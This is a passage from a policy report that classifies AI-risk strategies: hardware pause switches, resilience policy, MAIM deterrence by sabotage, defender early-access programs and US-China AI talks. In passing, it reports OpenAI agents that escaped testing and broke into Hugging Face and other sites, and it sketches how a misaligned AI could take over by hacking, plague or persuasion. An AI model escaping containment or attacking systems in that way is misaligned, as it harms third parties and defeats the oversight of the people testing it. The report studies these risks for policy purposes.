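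If liability isn't enough, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for one or two years at a critical moment. Manufacturers could put a security chip in industrial AI hardware that would let it keep running only if it received a signature every week from each of three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. The same signatures would authorize every machine, so no government could quietly exempt its own army. The scheme would exempt consumer computers, which is partly why he aims for 90 to 99% rather than 100%.

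The scheme gives each of the three bodies a veto over most of the world's AI. If each had an independent 5% chance per year of refusing to sign for a bad reason, the chance of at least one wrongful shutdown would be 1 − 0.95³, or about 14% a year. Requiring only two signatures would reduce that risk but make it easier to keep the machines running when they should stop. Both versions would create a rather powerful central authority, although Buterin distrusts such authorities.

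### Is he still defense-first?

Buterin's pause button resembles Barnett and Scher's off switch, but they want to hold AI back until alignment is solved, while he wants to use the time to build defenses. He calls both liability and the pause "temporary stopgaps" because he thinks whatever runs on a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop five years later.

That makes him defense-first. He would let companies keep developing AI without an agreement and stop them only if there were signs of a disaster. If attackers were gaining, he would limit computing power so defenders could catch up. He would use coordination to support defense, much as MIRI wants coordination to support alignment. His preference for defense is conditional, though. Even in 2023 he wondered whether an outright ban on extremely advanced AI research might be more popular than licensing a few developers.

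### Resilience for people who doubt superintelligence

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor recommend similar policies but have very different expectations. In *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), they expect AI to spread through society gradually, as electricity did, with people remaining in control. They want policymakers to concentrate on resilience, which means preparing now to limit the damage from attacks, accidents and surprises.

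They regard catastrophic misalignment as a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth. The asteroid was either going to hit or not, and more measurements could show which. Nuclear war is different, because no measurement can show in advance whether one will happen in the next decade.

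Their main argument is that an AI taking instructions too literally would fail long before anyone trusted it with something important. A robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible might run red lights or steal the paperclips, and its owner would switch it off. The break-in at Hugging Face supports this argument because OpenAI found out about its agents' behavior before giving them control of anything vital. But it also weakens the argument, because the agents did damage by attacking another company during testing, which was supposed to make them safe.

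Narayanan and Kapoor sort resilience policies into four groups:

- protecting democratic foundations such as a free press and fair labor markets
- building the capacity to respond, for example by hiring technical experts in government
- specific protections that help whatever AI turns out to be, such as early warning systems and legal protection for whistleblowers
- spreading AI and the power to regulate it more widely, including through open-weight models

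Narayanan and Kapoor hope that people who fear superintelligence can support the first three groups of policies. They admit that the fourth could make a superintelligence harder to control, but still recommend pursuing it cautiously while preparing to change course. Buterin wants a way to switch off most of the world's AI hardware, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor want policymakers to reject efforts to keep powerful AI in few hands. Someone could support air filters under either position, but the two conflict over what to do if a superintelligence seems near.

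In May 2026 they restated the case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. Controls on nuclear weapons work up to a point because enriched uranium is hard to get, but the methods for building AI are widely known. If restrictions delay the spread of a dangerous capability by only a few months, governments should use those months to prepare. To gain more time, a government would have to license models, restrict open weights and perhaps control what researchers publish.

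Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that software has for years been better than people at some of the work of finding security holes. Anyone could download it, including criminals, but defenders had better access to their own systems, so it became mostly a tool for defense. This precedent is encouraging, though the earlier tools didn't write and carry out attacks by themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim the next transition will be smooth, and they expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk.

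You can accept their policies without accepting their forecast. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their first essay, suggests that they may be right about policy because AI *isn't* normal, and that slowing defenders down while adversaries speed up would be a mistake. Its author also wants the West to keep control of the technology's direction, which is closer to putting strategic advantage first. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a July 2026 paper by Brian Jackson for the research organization RAND, likewise recommends resilience as part of a competitive national strategy. Support for resilience is therefore poor evidence, on its own, that someone puts defense first.

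Nearly everything *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al., 2024) recommends is defense, but the paper isn't defense-first because it presents adaptation as a complement to controls on developing and distributing AI. It defines adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a given capability once it has spread to a given extent. Society can avoid a harmful use, defend against it or repair the damage afterwards. With a hacking tool, that might mean deterring criminals from using it, securing the computers they attack and keeping backups.

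Narayanan and Kapoor can be classified as defense-first, but with low confidence. Their answer is clear, but recommending resilience costs two academics very little.

### Attackers choose where to attack

The strongest objection to defense-first is that attackers will look for the weakest defense. Suppose the defenses against cyberattacks, engineered diseases and mass deception have a 95%, 60% and 95% chance of holding for the next decade. If these chances are independent, the chance that all three hold is 0.95 × 0.60 × 0.95, or 54%. Raising both strong defenses to 99% increases this only to 59%, while raising the weak one to 90% increases it to 81%. The defense against engineered diseases may well be the weak one, since a new virus can spread around the world faster than factories can make a vaccine.

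Buterin has replied in an interview that strong defenses in one area can compensate for weak ones in another, as they often have in the past. This is true if an attack has to get through several defenses in succession. A terrorist who uses AI to design a virus still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. If a company that sells DNA has an 80% chance of noticing a suspicious order, and the terrorist has only a 30% chance of growing the virus, the plan has a 6% chance of working. But blocking one way to cause a catastrophe does nothing about a separate one, so making banks more secure doesn't protect anyone from influenza.

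Buterin's examples of technology repairing its own damage, such as smog and the ozone layer, were problems that people could study for decades, but an engineered pandemic might allow only weeks. He wants a system that could detect an outbreak and deliver a vaccine within a month, with cleaner air slowing the disease in the meantime. Cleaner air matters more than it might seem to, because a filter installed years ago works against a virus that nobody has identified yet.

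The objection is harder to answer when the attacker is a misaligned AI. Buterin says an AI could take over the world in three ways, by hacking computers, creating a plague, or persuading people to trust it or distrust each other. Each has a defense that people need anyway. This is a decent answer for systems about as capable as OpenAI's agents in July, which escaped through ordinary security holes that better defenses might have closed.

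Defense works poorly against an AI that people have already given access to their systems. A hospital can keep intruders out of its network, but if an AI runs the network, the hospital has given it the passwords. Narayanan and Kapoor would limit what the AI is allowed to do and keep people in charge of important decisions. They also think defenders can detect deception by examining the inside of the system. These are sensible precautions, but examining a model for deception is alignment research. Defense can therefore make a failure of alignment less damaging and give people longer to notice it, but it can't replace alignment if AI becomes much more capable than the people overseeing it.

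### Who pays for defense

Companies have little reason to pay for most of this, so Convergence Analysis wants governments to fund defensive research and give companies financial incentives to do more of it. The American government has done little so far, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay. Kapoor and Narayanan attribute this to the number of people who have to cooperate. A president can restrict a handful of AI companies with one order, but protecting thousands of schools and hospitals takes legislation, budgets and coordination among several agencies.

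Buterin has paid for some of it himself. In 2021 he received a huge, unexpected gift of the cryptocurrency Shiba Inu and gave much of it to CryptoRelief, an Indian Covid relief fund. The following year, CryptoRelief returned $100 million to him for higher-risk medical projects, and he put it into a new fund called Balvi. The grants he lists include ultraviolet light that disinfects air, low-cost air-quality monitors, vaccines and software that searches public data for early signs of an epidemic. Balvi requires the projects to be open source.

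Buterin gave a larger part of the same windfall, worth about $665 million on paper, to the Future of Life Institute, which now campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. This doesn't make him coordination-first, because he gave it in 2021, before he had written about d/acc and before the institute called for a pause. The size of a gift can therefore be a poor guide to the donor's priorities. Balvi is better evidence because Buterin chose what it would work on, although he was spending money he had never expected to have. This report classifies him as defense-first with moderate confidence.

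He is also interested in how to decide which open-source projects deserve money. People are bad at judging what something is worth to humanity. In a well-known study, participants offered about $80 to save birds, whether the number was 2,000 or 200,000. In his "deep funding" method, jurors judge something easier: how much each of two projects contributed to a third. Each juror makes only a small sample of these comparisons. Anyone can submit an AI model that estimates the rest, and the method combines the models in whatever proportions best match the jurors' answers. This could direct money to obscure code that much of the internet depends on, but it doesn't raise that money.

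The largest promise comes from OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, which in October 2025 committed $25 billion to health and AI resilience combined. It didn't say how it would split the money, so the amount for defense will become clear only from its grants. If resilience got a tenth, that would be $2.5 billion, or 25 times Balvi's $100 million, but the foundation could spend most of the $25 billion on curing diseases and still keep its promise.

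### Early access for defenders

Like Google with its Fairwind Program, Anthropic and OpenAI give some defenders access that the public doesn't get. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting security holes. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic let selected companies and organizations that maintain important software use the model to find and fix holes in their own systems. It promised up to $100 million in free use and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. The donations are easier to value, because free use costs Anthropic only the computing power, not the price it would charge a customer.

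OpenAI's Daybreak program relies more on limiting what a model will do. The public version of GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced hacking requests, and in September OpenAI planned to use Daybreak to widen access and loosen those restrictions for cyber work. OpenAI can sell Astra to everyone else in the meantime, so it gives up less than it would by withholding the whole model. But this approach depends more on the refusals working, since an attacker who gets around them has the same model as the defenders.

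Kapoor and Narayanan call Glasswing "important but insufficient", mainly because of who it leaves out. A large software company has engineers who can check a thousand suspected flaws and repair the real ones, while a rural school district may have one person to look after its computers and telephones. Kapoor and Narayanan want AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals and small government offices, and rewards for people who find flaws in software that no technology company owns.

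### How much time does early access buy?

Restricting a model helps only until attackers can get an equally capable one elsewhere. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that open-weight models are about four months behind the best closed ones. The UK's AI Security Institute puts the lag at four to seven months on hacking tasks.

Whether that is enough depends on how quickly defenders work. Suppose they need one month to find a hole and another to write a patch. At a well-run company, half of the machines that are still vulnerable then get the patch each month. At a hospital, where staff can't easily switch off equipment, patching half of them takes three months. If a comparable open-weight model arrives after a lag of *L* months, and patching half of the vulnerable machines takes *h* months, the share still vulnerable when the model arrives is 0.5^((*L* − 2)/*h*).

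| Lag of open-weight models | Company, *h* = 1 | Hospital, *h* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 25% | 63% |
| 7 months | 3% | 31% |

The patching times are assumptions, but they show why early access helps some defenders much more than others. With a four-month lag, a hospital that learned to patch as quickly as the company would reduce its vulnerable share from 63% to 25%, while keeping open-weight models away for three more months would reduce it only to 31%. Under these assumptions, hiring people to install patches does more good than a successful restriction on open models, which would probably also be very unpopular.

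The real head start could be shorter. Spies could steal the model, or a competitor could release a similar one with weaker safeguards. Attackers can also compare the code before and after a patch to find out what was wrong. Google's restricted launches lasted only 13 days, which under these assumptions isn't long enough to find most holes, let alone repair them, though attackers would still face the public version's safeguards. On the other hand, a lab that gave defenders access two months before release would add two months to the lag.

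A program like Glasswing has to start again with every large advance, because the next model will find security holes that the last one missed. If advances come faster than hospitals can install patches, the backlog of uninstalled patches grows.

### Can a lab that builds the weapon be defense-first?

A lab that builds a powerful hacking tool and then helps people defend against it is partly solving a problem it created. The lab's supporters would say that someone else would have built the tool within months, and that it is better if the first developer warns everybody. Open-weight models lag only a short time behind the leading models, which supports this argument. But followers are close behind partly because they learn from the leader, so the lab may also be making the danger arrive sooner.

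Suppose a lab's work means criminals get a capability two months sooner, but its early-access program gives defenders four months to prepare. Defenders in the program are better off than if they and the criminals had received the tool together two months later. A hospital left out of the program loses two months and gains nothing. The argument for building first is therefore much stronger for a lab that helps the weakest defenders as well as the largest software companies.

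Early access can help defense without making a lab defense-first. By the definition used here, a defense-first lab would decide when to release a model, or even when to train one, based on the state of society's defenses. Withholding Mythos Preview is the closest any lab has come, because Anthropic gave up sales of a finished model. But a company worried about lawsuits might have done the same, and Anthropic finished training another model by July. It isn't known to have tied its training schedule to how many security holes its partners had repaired.

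Glasswing and Daybreak are therefore evidence that Anthropic and OpenAI care about defense, but they don't change either company's classification. Stronger evidence would be a pre-announced rule that a model with new hacking abilities stays restricted until, say, 90% of the hospitals and power companies in the program have installed the patches. With a four-month lag, the hospitals in the example would fall far short of that target, and the lab would have to keep its model off the market while competitors sold theirs.

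## National-security strategists and governments

National-security strategists worry that one state will use advanced AI to dominate the others, or that its rivals will start a war to prevent this. Their best-known plan is *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google. Alexandr Wang was then running Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers and works for the Pentagon.

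*Superintelligence Strategy* rejects three other strategies. It argues that leaving AI alone would give terrorists access to dangerous tools, and that a voluntary moratorium would be unenforceable. A U.S. government "Manhattan Project" to build superintelligence before anyone else would frighten rivals into acting first. Satellites could easily spot the enormous data center it would need, and China would have reason to act before the project succeeded, since it could end up at the mercy of the United States if the Americans kept control of their superintelligence and would be in danger along with everyone else if they lost it.

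Their own strategy has three parts. The first is deterrence, in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate the world with AI. The second is nonproliferation, which means keeping AI that could help build weapons away from terrorists and other rogue actors, for example by tracking advanced chips much as governments track enriched uranium. The third is competitiveness, which includes making more chips at home and securing the supply of military drones.

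### How deterrence by sabotage would work

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the first part Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, a state that detects a rival's dangerous project threatens to disable it, and the rival holds back.

Detection requires a line that spies or inspectors can see being crossed. The strategy's main line is an "intelligence recursion", which Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) define in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* as fully autonomous AI research and development, as distinct from today's AI-assisted research. A rival has to notice the change while there is still time to act. David Abecassis of MIRI argues that a recursion could be over in days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that it would take months or years according to most projections.

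Even with months to spare, a foreign intelligence agency would struggle to tell the two kinds of research apart without very good spies. METR needed Anthropic's internal data to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and was still unsure of the answer.

For the threat to be credible, rivals must be able to stop the project and willing to face the consequences. They could start by spying, then secretly sabotage training runs, then attack cooling systems or power supplies, and finally bomb the data center. Rivals currently seem able to stop a project. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that frontier data centers are too large and hot to hide underground easily, that security at most labs is lax, and that a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Rivals' willingness is less certain, because bombing a data center in a country with nuclear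 weapons could start a nuclear war.

A threatened state will hold back only if it prefers that to going ahead and risking an attack. It must also believe that holding back will spare it from attack, and that its rivals aren't secretly doing what they have forbidden it to do.

A rough calculation shows how demanding this is. Suppose a state values winning the race at 100, would lose 20 if rivals wrecked its project, and gets 0 if it holds back. If *q* is the chance that rivals wreck the project, racing is worth

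100(1 − *q*) − 20*q*

which is positive unless *q* is above 100/120, or 83%. Rivals have to detect the project in time, decide to attack and succeed. If each of these has an independent 90% chance, *q* is 0.9³, or 73%, and the state races anyway. If it suspects that a rival is racing in secret, holding back looks worse than 0 and deterrence is harder still.

### Criticisms and replies

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organization RAND question whether sabotage would deter anyone, because a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is wrecked. Abecassis makes a similar argument. On this view, the loss of 20 in the calculation becomes 0, and sabotage deters only if it is certain.

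Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a state determined to race would have to spend heavily to protect its project, whether or not an attack came. If protection costs 30, racing is worthwhile only when *q* is below 70/120, or 58%, so the 73% chance of sabotage is now enough to deter it. But protection also makes sabotage less likely to succeed. If it cuts the chance of a successful attack from 90% to 60%, *q* falls to 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.6, or 49%, and the state races again. The reply therefore works only while data centers remain hard to protect.

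They also argue that deterrence can be useful even if it doesn't prevent superintelligence. If states threaten to attack only projects that use the riskiest methods, such as a recursion, a rival may choose safer ones. This aim is more modest than preventing superintelligence and easier to defend.

Several critics object that the line is too vague. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion is fairly specific, and that deterrence often works without an exact line. For example, American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and nobody has tested them. Hendrycks and Khoja add that if all other communication fails, a state can use an early act of sabotage to warn another state that it has gone too far.

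That last point conflicts with the quieter kinds of sabotage. A lab whose training run fails for no clear reason may blame a bug and start again. Hendrycks and Khoja say that deterrence doesn't depend on knowing who carried out an attack, because the risk of sabotage is enough. The risk may be enough, but sabotage works as a warning only if the victim recognizes it as one.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford is skeptical of the comparison with nuclear deterrence. He and Oscar Delaney also doubt that either superpower could gain a decisive lead, since their AI capabilities are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that recursive AI improvement could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one. They also say the comparison with nuclear weapons was mainly a teaching aid. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, while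 MAIM relies on the threat of destroying a project before it is finished, much as the United States has tried to do with Iran's nuclear program.

Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", while Hendrycks and Khoja call it self-defense against a bid for total power. Who is right depends on the purpose of the targeted project, which a rival may have to guess. Critics also fear attacks based on bad intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that this is dangerous but say the danger would exist in any race for superintelligence, with or without MAIM. That is a fair reply, but a doctrine that legitimizes sabotage could still make a mistaken attack more likely.

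They advise states not to protect AI projects against sabotage so heavily that the protection looks like a drastic escalation, whereas nearly every other strategy favors the best possible security at AI labs. Barnett and Scher thought mutual sabotage would need security that stops terrorists but not foreign governments, and nobody has shown how to build that.

### Coordination, defense or competition?

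MAIM can be read as coordination by threat, in which states would share an understanding of what none of them may do and eventually inspect one another's data centers. Hendrycks and Khoja think governments won't rush into inspections without a strong reason, which deterrence would give them. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* discusses MAIM alongside an earlier proposal for an agreement whose members would be willing to bomb an outsider's data center. Under that proposal, states would use force to protect an agreement they had already made, while MAIM's threat of force might lead to one.

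The strategy can also be read as defense, because each state is protecting itself from domination and the second part, nonproliferation, protects everyone from terrorists. But a defense-first strategy accepts that capable AI will spread, whereas nonproliferation tries to stop the most dangerous AI from spreading.

The third part, competitiveness, resembles strategic advantage but rules out a rush to build superintelligence, the one move that might decide the contest. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want America to be strong, and their strategy lets companies and armies compete in nearly everything.

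If a rival pulled ahead, they would threaten its project and, if necessary, disable it, whereas a strategist who put advantage first would speed up. This response is better evidence of their priority than any of these readings. It places their stated priority closest to coordination-first, in a coercive form. Confidence is low because the limit isn't legally binding and they sacrificed little by publishing the strategy.

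### Aschenbrenner's project

In his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner expected AI systems to automate AI research within a few years and quickly produce superintelligence, which would give its owner a decisive military advantage. He thought the US government would and should take charge of a national project because private labs couldn't keep their secrets from Chinese spies.

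He argued that winning the race by a wide margin is the best way to make it safe. If the United States is comfortably ahead, it can use part of its lead to work on alignment at the most dangerous moment, when AI systems are designing their successors. With China right behind, any delay could lose the race, so the project would be tempted to cut corners.

The argument depends on the size of the lead. A project that stopped for six months of alignment work would still be 18 months ahead if it started with a 24-month lead, but two months behind if it started with a four-month lead. If Wildeford and Delaney are right that the two countries are only months apart, there is very little time for such a stop. A government might widen the lead with better security and chip controls, but Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang object to the whole idea because a wider lead gives rivals more reason to attack. MIRI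 doubts that such a project could also keep its AI under control.

Aschenbrenner favors speeding up when a rival is close behind, so his stated priority is strategic advantage, with alignment as one of its purposes. He later founded an investment fund that bets on the growth of AI. The fund fits his forecast, but someone with the same forecast and a different strategy could make the same investments, so confidence in this classification is low.

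### What the strategists did next

In June 2025, three months after *Superintelligence Strategy* appeared, Meta bought a large stake in Scale AI and hired Wang, who now leads its AI development. His move is consistent with the paper, which doesn't call for companies to stop building AI. Zuckerberg's promise to use most of Meta's computing power to serve people, and not to race toward recursive self-improvement, also fits the line the paper draws. But Wang may have had little to do with that promise.

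Meta's open-weight models are harder to reconcile with Wang's support for nonproliferation, since the rogue actors the strategy is meant to keep out can also get them. The two are compatible if the models Meta releases are too weak to help anyone build a weapon. If Wang persuaded Meta to withhold a powerful open model that it wanted to release, that would be good evidence of his priorities.

Schmidt was an early investor in Anthropic and has funded a company that builds drones for Ukraine, so he could profit if governments took the paper's advice on drones. This is a conflict of interest, but it doesn't show that money shaped his views. He chaired a federal commission on AI and national security from 2018 to 2021, so he was already urging America to compete before he wrote the paper.

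Hendrycks became a safety adviser to xAI in 2023 and to Scale AI in 2024, for a salary of one dollar at each. The pay makes a financial motive unlikely, but the roles show only that he was willing to work with labs. More relevant evidence comes from his center's lobbying arm, the CAIS Action Fund, which has urged policymakers to adopt all three parts of the strategy. This lobbying is consistent with believing in the strategy, but almost any think tank would lobby for its own plan.

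None of this changes how the strategy is classified. The three have different jobs and interests, and a paper they signed together in 2025 doesn't establish what each would put first in November 2026.

### Could a leading state reassure its rivals?

Both strategies assume that rivals will expect the worst of a country with superintelligence. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask whether the United States could instead convince other countries that it wouldn't "trample" them, meaning use such power to threaten their survival. Their aim is to make America safer, since a frightened rival might start a war to stop American AI development. That could happen even if AI can't give any country a decisive advantage, and they aren't sure that it can.

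A government cannot prove that its intentions are peaceful by spending money up front. The test of costly acts used here for companies fails in this case because it needs an expensive act that only a peaceful country would take. Suppose avoiding a war is worth 50 to the United States whether its intentions are peaceful or aggressive, and an aggressive United States also expects to gain 100 by dominating its rivals later. To avoid the war, a peaceful government would pay up to 50 and an aggressive one up to 150, so the aggressive government would pay for any signal that the peaceful one would.

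Losses that depend on later behavior work better. The United States could place assets worth 120 with a third party and forfeit them if it trampled anyone. It would gain 100 by trampling but lose 120, while a country that kept its word would lose nothing. Patell and Guest suggest using AI chips for this. The United States could house many of its chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. That country could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise.

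They see two general problems. First, AI may change the stakes. If powerful AI raises the gain from trampling to 1,000, assets worth 120 are no longer enough, and an aggressive country might also be able to take those assets back by force. Second, intentions change, because new people take office and people already in office may become more aggressive once they can win easily.

For these reasons Patell and Guest regard private diplomatic assurances as cheap talk, although regular talks are useful for negotiating stronger commitments and learning whether rivals believe them. They suggest several modest measures to use together:

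- writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that specify how American AI models should behave
- appointing officials with a record of caution about using force
- giving Congress more oversight of secret weapons programs and covert action
- requiring the president to consult Congress before a first strike, including one that involves no soldiers

More speculative ideas include weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. The safest guarantee would be AI that can't help with trampling at all, but this would require solving much of the alignment problem and proving to a suspicious rival that no other AI exists in secret. Such a model would also have to refuse to help build a successor without the same limits.

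If rivals were certain that the United States wanted to dominate them and would soon be able to, these measures probably wouldn't reassure them enough. But governments will be unsure about both and may expect to catch up, so several weak measures together could be enough to make war look like the worse choice. Patell and Guest criticize Hendrycks and Khoja for assuming that states can't trust one another with superintelligence and not considering that a state could try to earn trust. The criticism is fair, but most of the stronger measures have never been tried.

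### The United States

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI). Each company agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. NDTV Profit reported that the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it morally binding. It doesn't limit how capable a model may become. It also required little of the government, which didn't have to spend money or pass a law.

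Three days earlier, Trump had said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The remark makes his administration's priorities fairly clear. It also reflects a choice, because his Commerce Department had ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 in June, and a government that can stop one model could try to set rules for all of them.

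Controls on chip exports are better evidence because they cost American companies sales. On November 16, the Commerce Department tightened them to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips through data centers in other countries. The rule requires licenses for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies with headquarters in the United States, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. That exemption would make sense for a government trying to stay ahead, but not for one trying to limit computing power everywhere.

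Trump's remarks on future sales support this reading. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that in a Fox News interview he suggested letting Nvidia sell Blackwell chips to Chinese buyers in two or three years, after newer chips have overtaken them. That policy would preserve a gap between the two countries without limiting how far either can advance. It also goes against Patell and Guest's idea of leaving American chips in another country's hands.

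But the controls have been inconsistent. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, an older but still powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25% of the revenue. This suggests that the government isn't focused entirely on keeping its lead. In November 2026 Trump put off tougher limits, telling reporters that he didn't want to insult China just before his visit. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that the Commerce Department was too slow to restrict some Nvidia chips.

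Chips approved for export aren't necessarily exported, either. Nvidia's August forecast for the next quarter assumed no data-center revenue from China, according to HotHardware, which suggests that direct sales were small whatever the rules allowed. But the forecast isn't a count of chips shipped, and it doesn't cover smuggled chips or those that Chinese firms rent abroad. Beijing could also have reduced sales by discouraging its own companies from buying, so even reliable shipping figures wouldn't measure the effect of American policy alone.

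The US government's stated priority and its conduct both suggest that it puts strategic advantage first, though this classification carries moderate confidence. Trump has clearly refused to slow AI development, and the chip controls are the one sustained sacrifice the government has made for strategic advantage. The main alternative explanation is that his motive is commercial, and he may be trying to sell as much American AI as possible without an embarrassing loss of leadership.

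### The talks with China

Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on September 20. The two sides kept chip controls out of the discussion. Five days later, after a summit in Washington, the governments announced a channel for reporting incidents and a regular dialogue on risks and benefits.

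The White House announced a "Super Intelligence" dialogue with China, which the Chinese State Council called an AI dialogue, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The difference is mostly one of taste, but a channel for sharing AI incidents needs agreed terms. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, said that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on which incidents to pass on. He thinks one likely example would be an AI agent breaking into websites in either country, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

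Such a channel could prevent a war. If an American company's escaped AI agents shut down a Chinese hospital, a quick call could persuade Beijing that nobody had ordered an attack. The channel would also help states practicing MAIM, which need to tell accidents from aggression. But it places no limits on either country, and a country that put strategic advantage first would want one too.

In a speech on November 10, Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).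 This is broader than the 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. But taking part could mean anything from choosing each target to approving a plan once a month, and neither side has explained how the other could check compliance.

BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes a more ambitious result, but other accounts of the meeting don't confirm it. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, the only AI commitment in the Chinese summary was to more cooperation.

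Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the limited results in September may be close to the most the US-China relationship allows. He argues that both countries have something to lose by stopping, because America is ahead in AI and China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

These talks clearly show the second problem that Patell and Guest describe, changing intentions. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". He had two years left in office, and his party had just lost both chambers of Congress. Because his assurance depends on who is president, it gives Beijing little to rely on after he leaves.

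### What China says it wants

Xi said in Washington in September that the United States and China must keep AI "always under human control", as quoted in Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). China has also called for a global AI organization open to every country. Trump claimed that China, like him, wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", but Xi's own words were more cautious.

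None of these statements makes an agreement a condition for building more capable AI. Like the older statements in MIRI's memo, they show a willingness to talk but don't commit Beijing to act.

China has been firmer about chips. Its Commerce Ministry said it was "strongly dissatisfied" with the November rule and threatened countermeasures. China has strong leverage because chipmakers and arms manufacturers need gallium, germanium and antimony, and its suspension of a ban on exporting these minerals to the United States was due to expire at the end of the month. Its opposition to the chip controls doesn't show what it puts first, because it would want the chips whether it aimed to win a race, sell ordinary services or build defenses.

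The best label for China is "no identifiable priority", with low confidence. The public evidence doesn't clearly show what China would do if it fell behind, and it includes no case where China gave something up in a way that would indicate which strategy it follows. "Strategic advantage" may well be the correct label, and VOA describes both governments as seeing AI that way.

### Does strategic advantage need its own category?

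A fourth category is needed because none of the three describes the American government well. Its chip controls exempt American companies, so they aren't a limit on AI development. Their purpose is to keep a capability from spreading, which isn't defense in the sense used here. The government also refuses to slow down, so it doesn't treat alignment as what decides success. Without a fourth category, the most powerful government involved would fall under "none of the three", together with companies that mainly want to make money.

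The category should be narrow, because almost every American lab says that democracies must stay ahead, and *Superintelligence Strategy* devotes one of its three parts to competitiveness. An actor belongs in the category only if it would respond to a close rival by speeding up, or by holding the rival back while continuing at full speed itself. Aschenbrenner and the US government meet this test. *Superintelligence Strategy* doesn't, because it argues that nobody should make the final dash to superintelligence.

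| As of November 30, 2026 | Response to a rival close behind | Classification | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025 strategy) | Threaten its project, offer inspections | Coordination-first, by threat | Low |
| Aschenbrenner (2024 essays) | Speed up, then spend part of the lead on alignment | Strategic advantage | Low |
| US government | Restrict its chips, put no brakes on American labs | Strategic advantage | Moderate |
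| Chinese government | Not stated | No identifiable priority | Low |

An entry in the fourth category also needs a note on what the lead is for. Aschenbrenner would use it to make superintelligence safe, so his plan would fail by his own standard if the project never stopped to do that. Trump hasn't said what, if anything, would make him use up any of America's lead.

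## Where the three categories stop fitting

A fourth category, strategic advantage, covers the American government, but it doesn't help classify an act that several strategies recommend. In July 2026 Altman said on a podcast that developers might have to slow AI down to "give ourselves enough time for society to harden" against new capabilities, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Slowing down together is coordination and hardening society is defense, but Altman's company fits the alignment-first category better than either.

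### One act, several purposes

Four acts that came up as evidence in earlier sections have the same problem:

| Act | Alignment | Coordination | Defense | Strategic advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders may notice misbehavior that the lab missed | Rivals can check that a lab respects a shared limit | Evaluators can warn of new hacking abilities before release | The government learns how far ahead its labs are |
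| Export controls on chips | A longer lead leaves time for safety work | Tracking chips is practice for enforcing a treaty | Foreign attackers get strong AI later | China falls further behind |
| Early access for defenders | A small group of users may expose misbehavior before wide release | Very little | Defenders repair holes before attackers find them | American companies and agencies get the model first |
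| Waiting period on self-improvement | Researchers can study the new model | Every developer obeys the same speed limit | Hospitals have time to install patches | The leader stays ahead if everybody waits |

Only one of the 16 cells is nearly empty, so a count of acts by category would mostly depend on how the person counting interprets each act.

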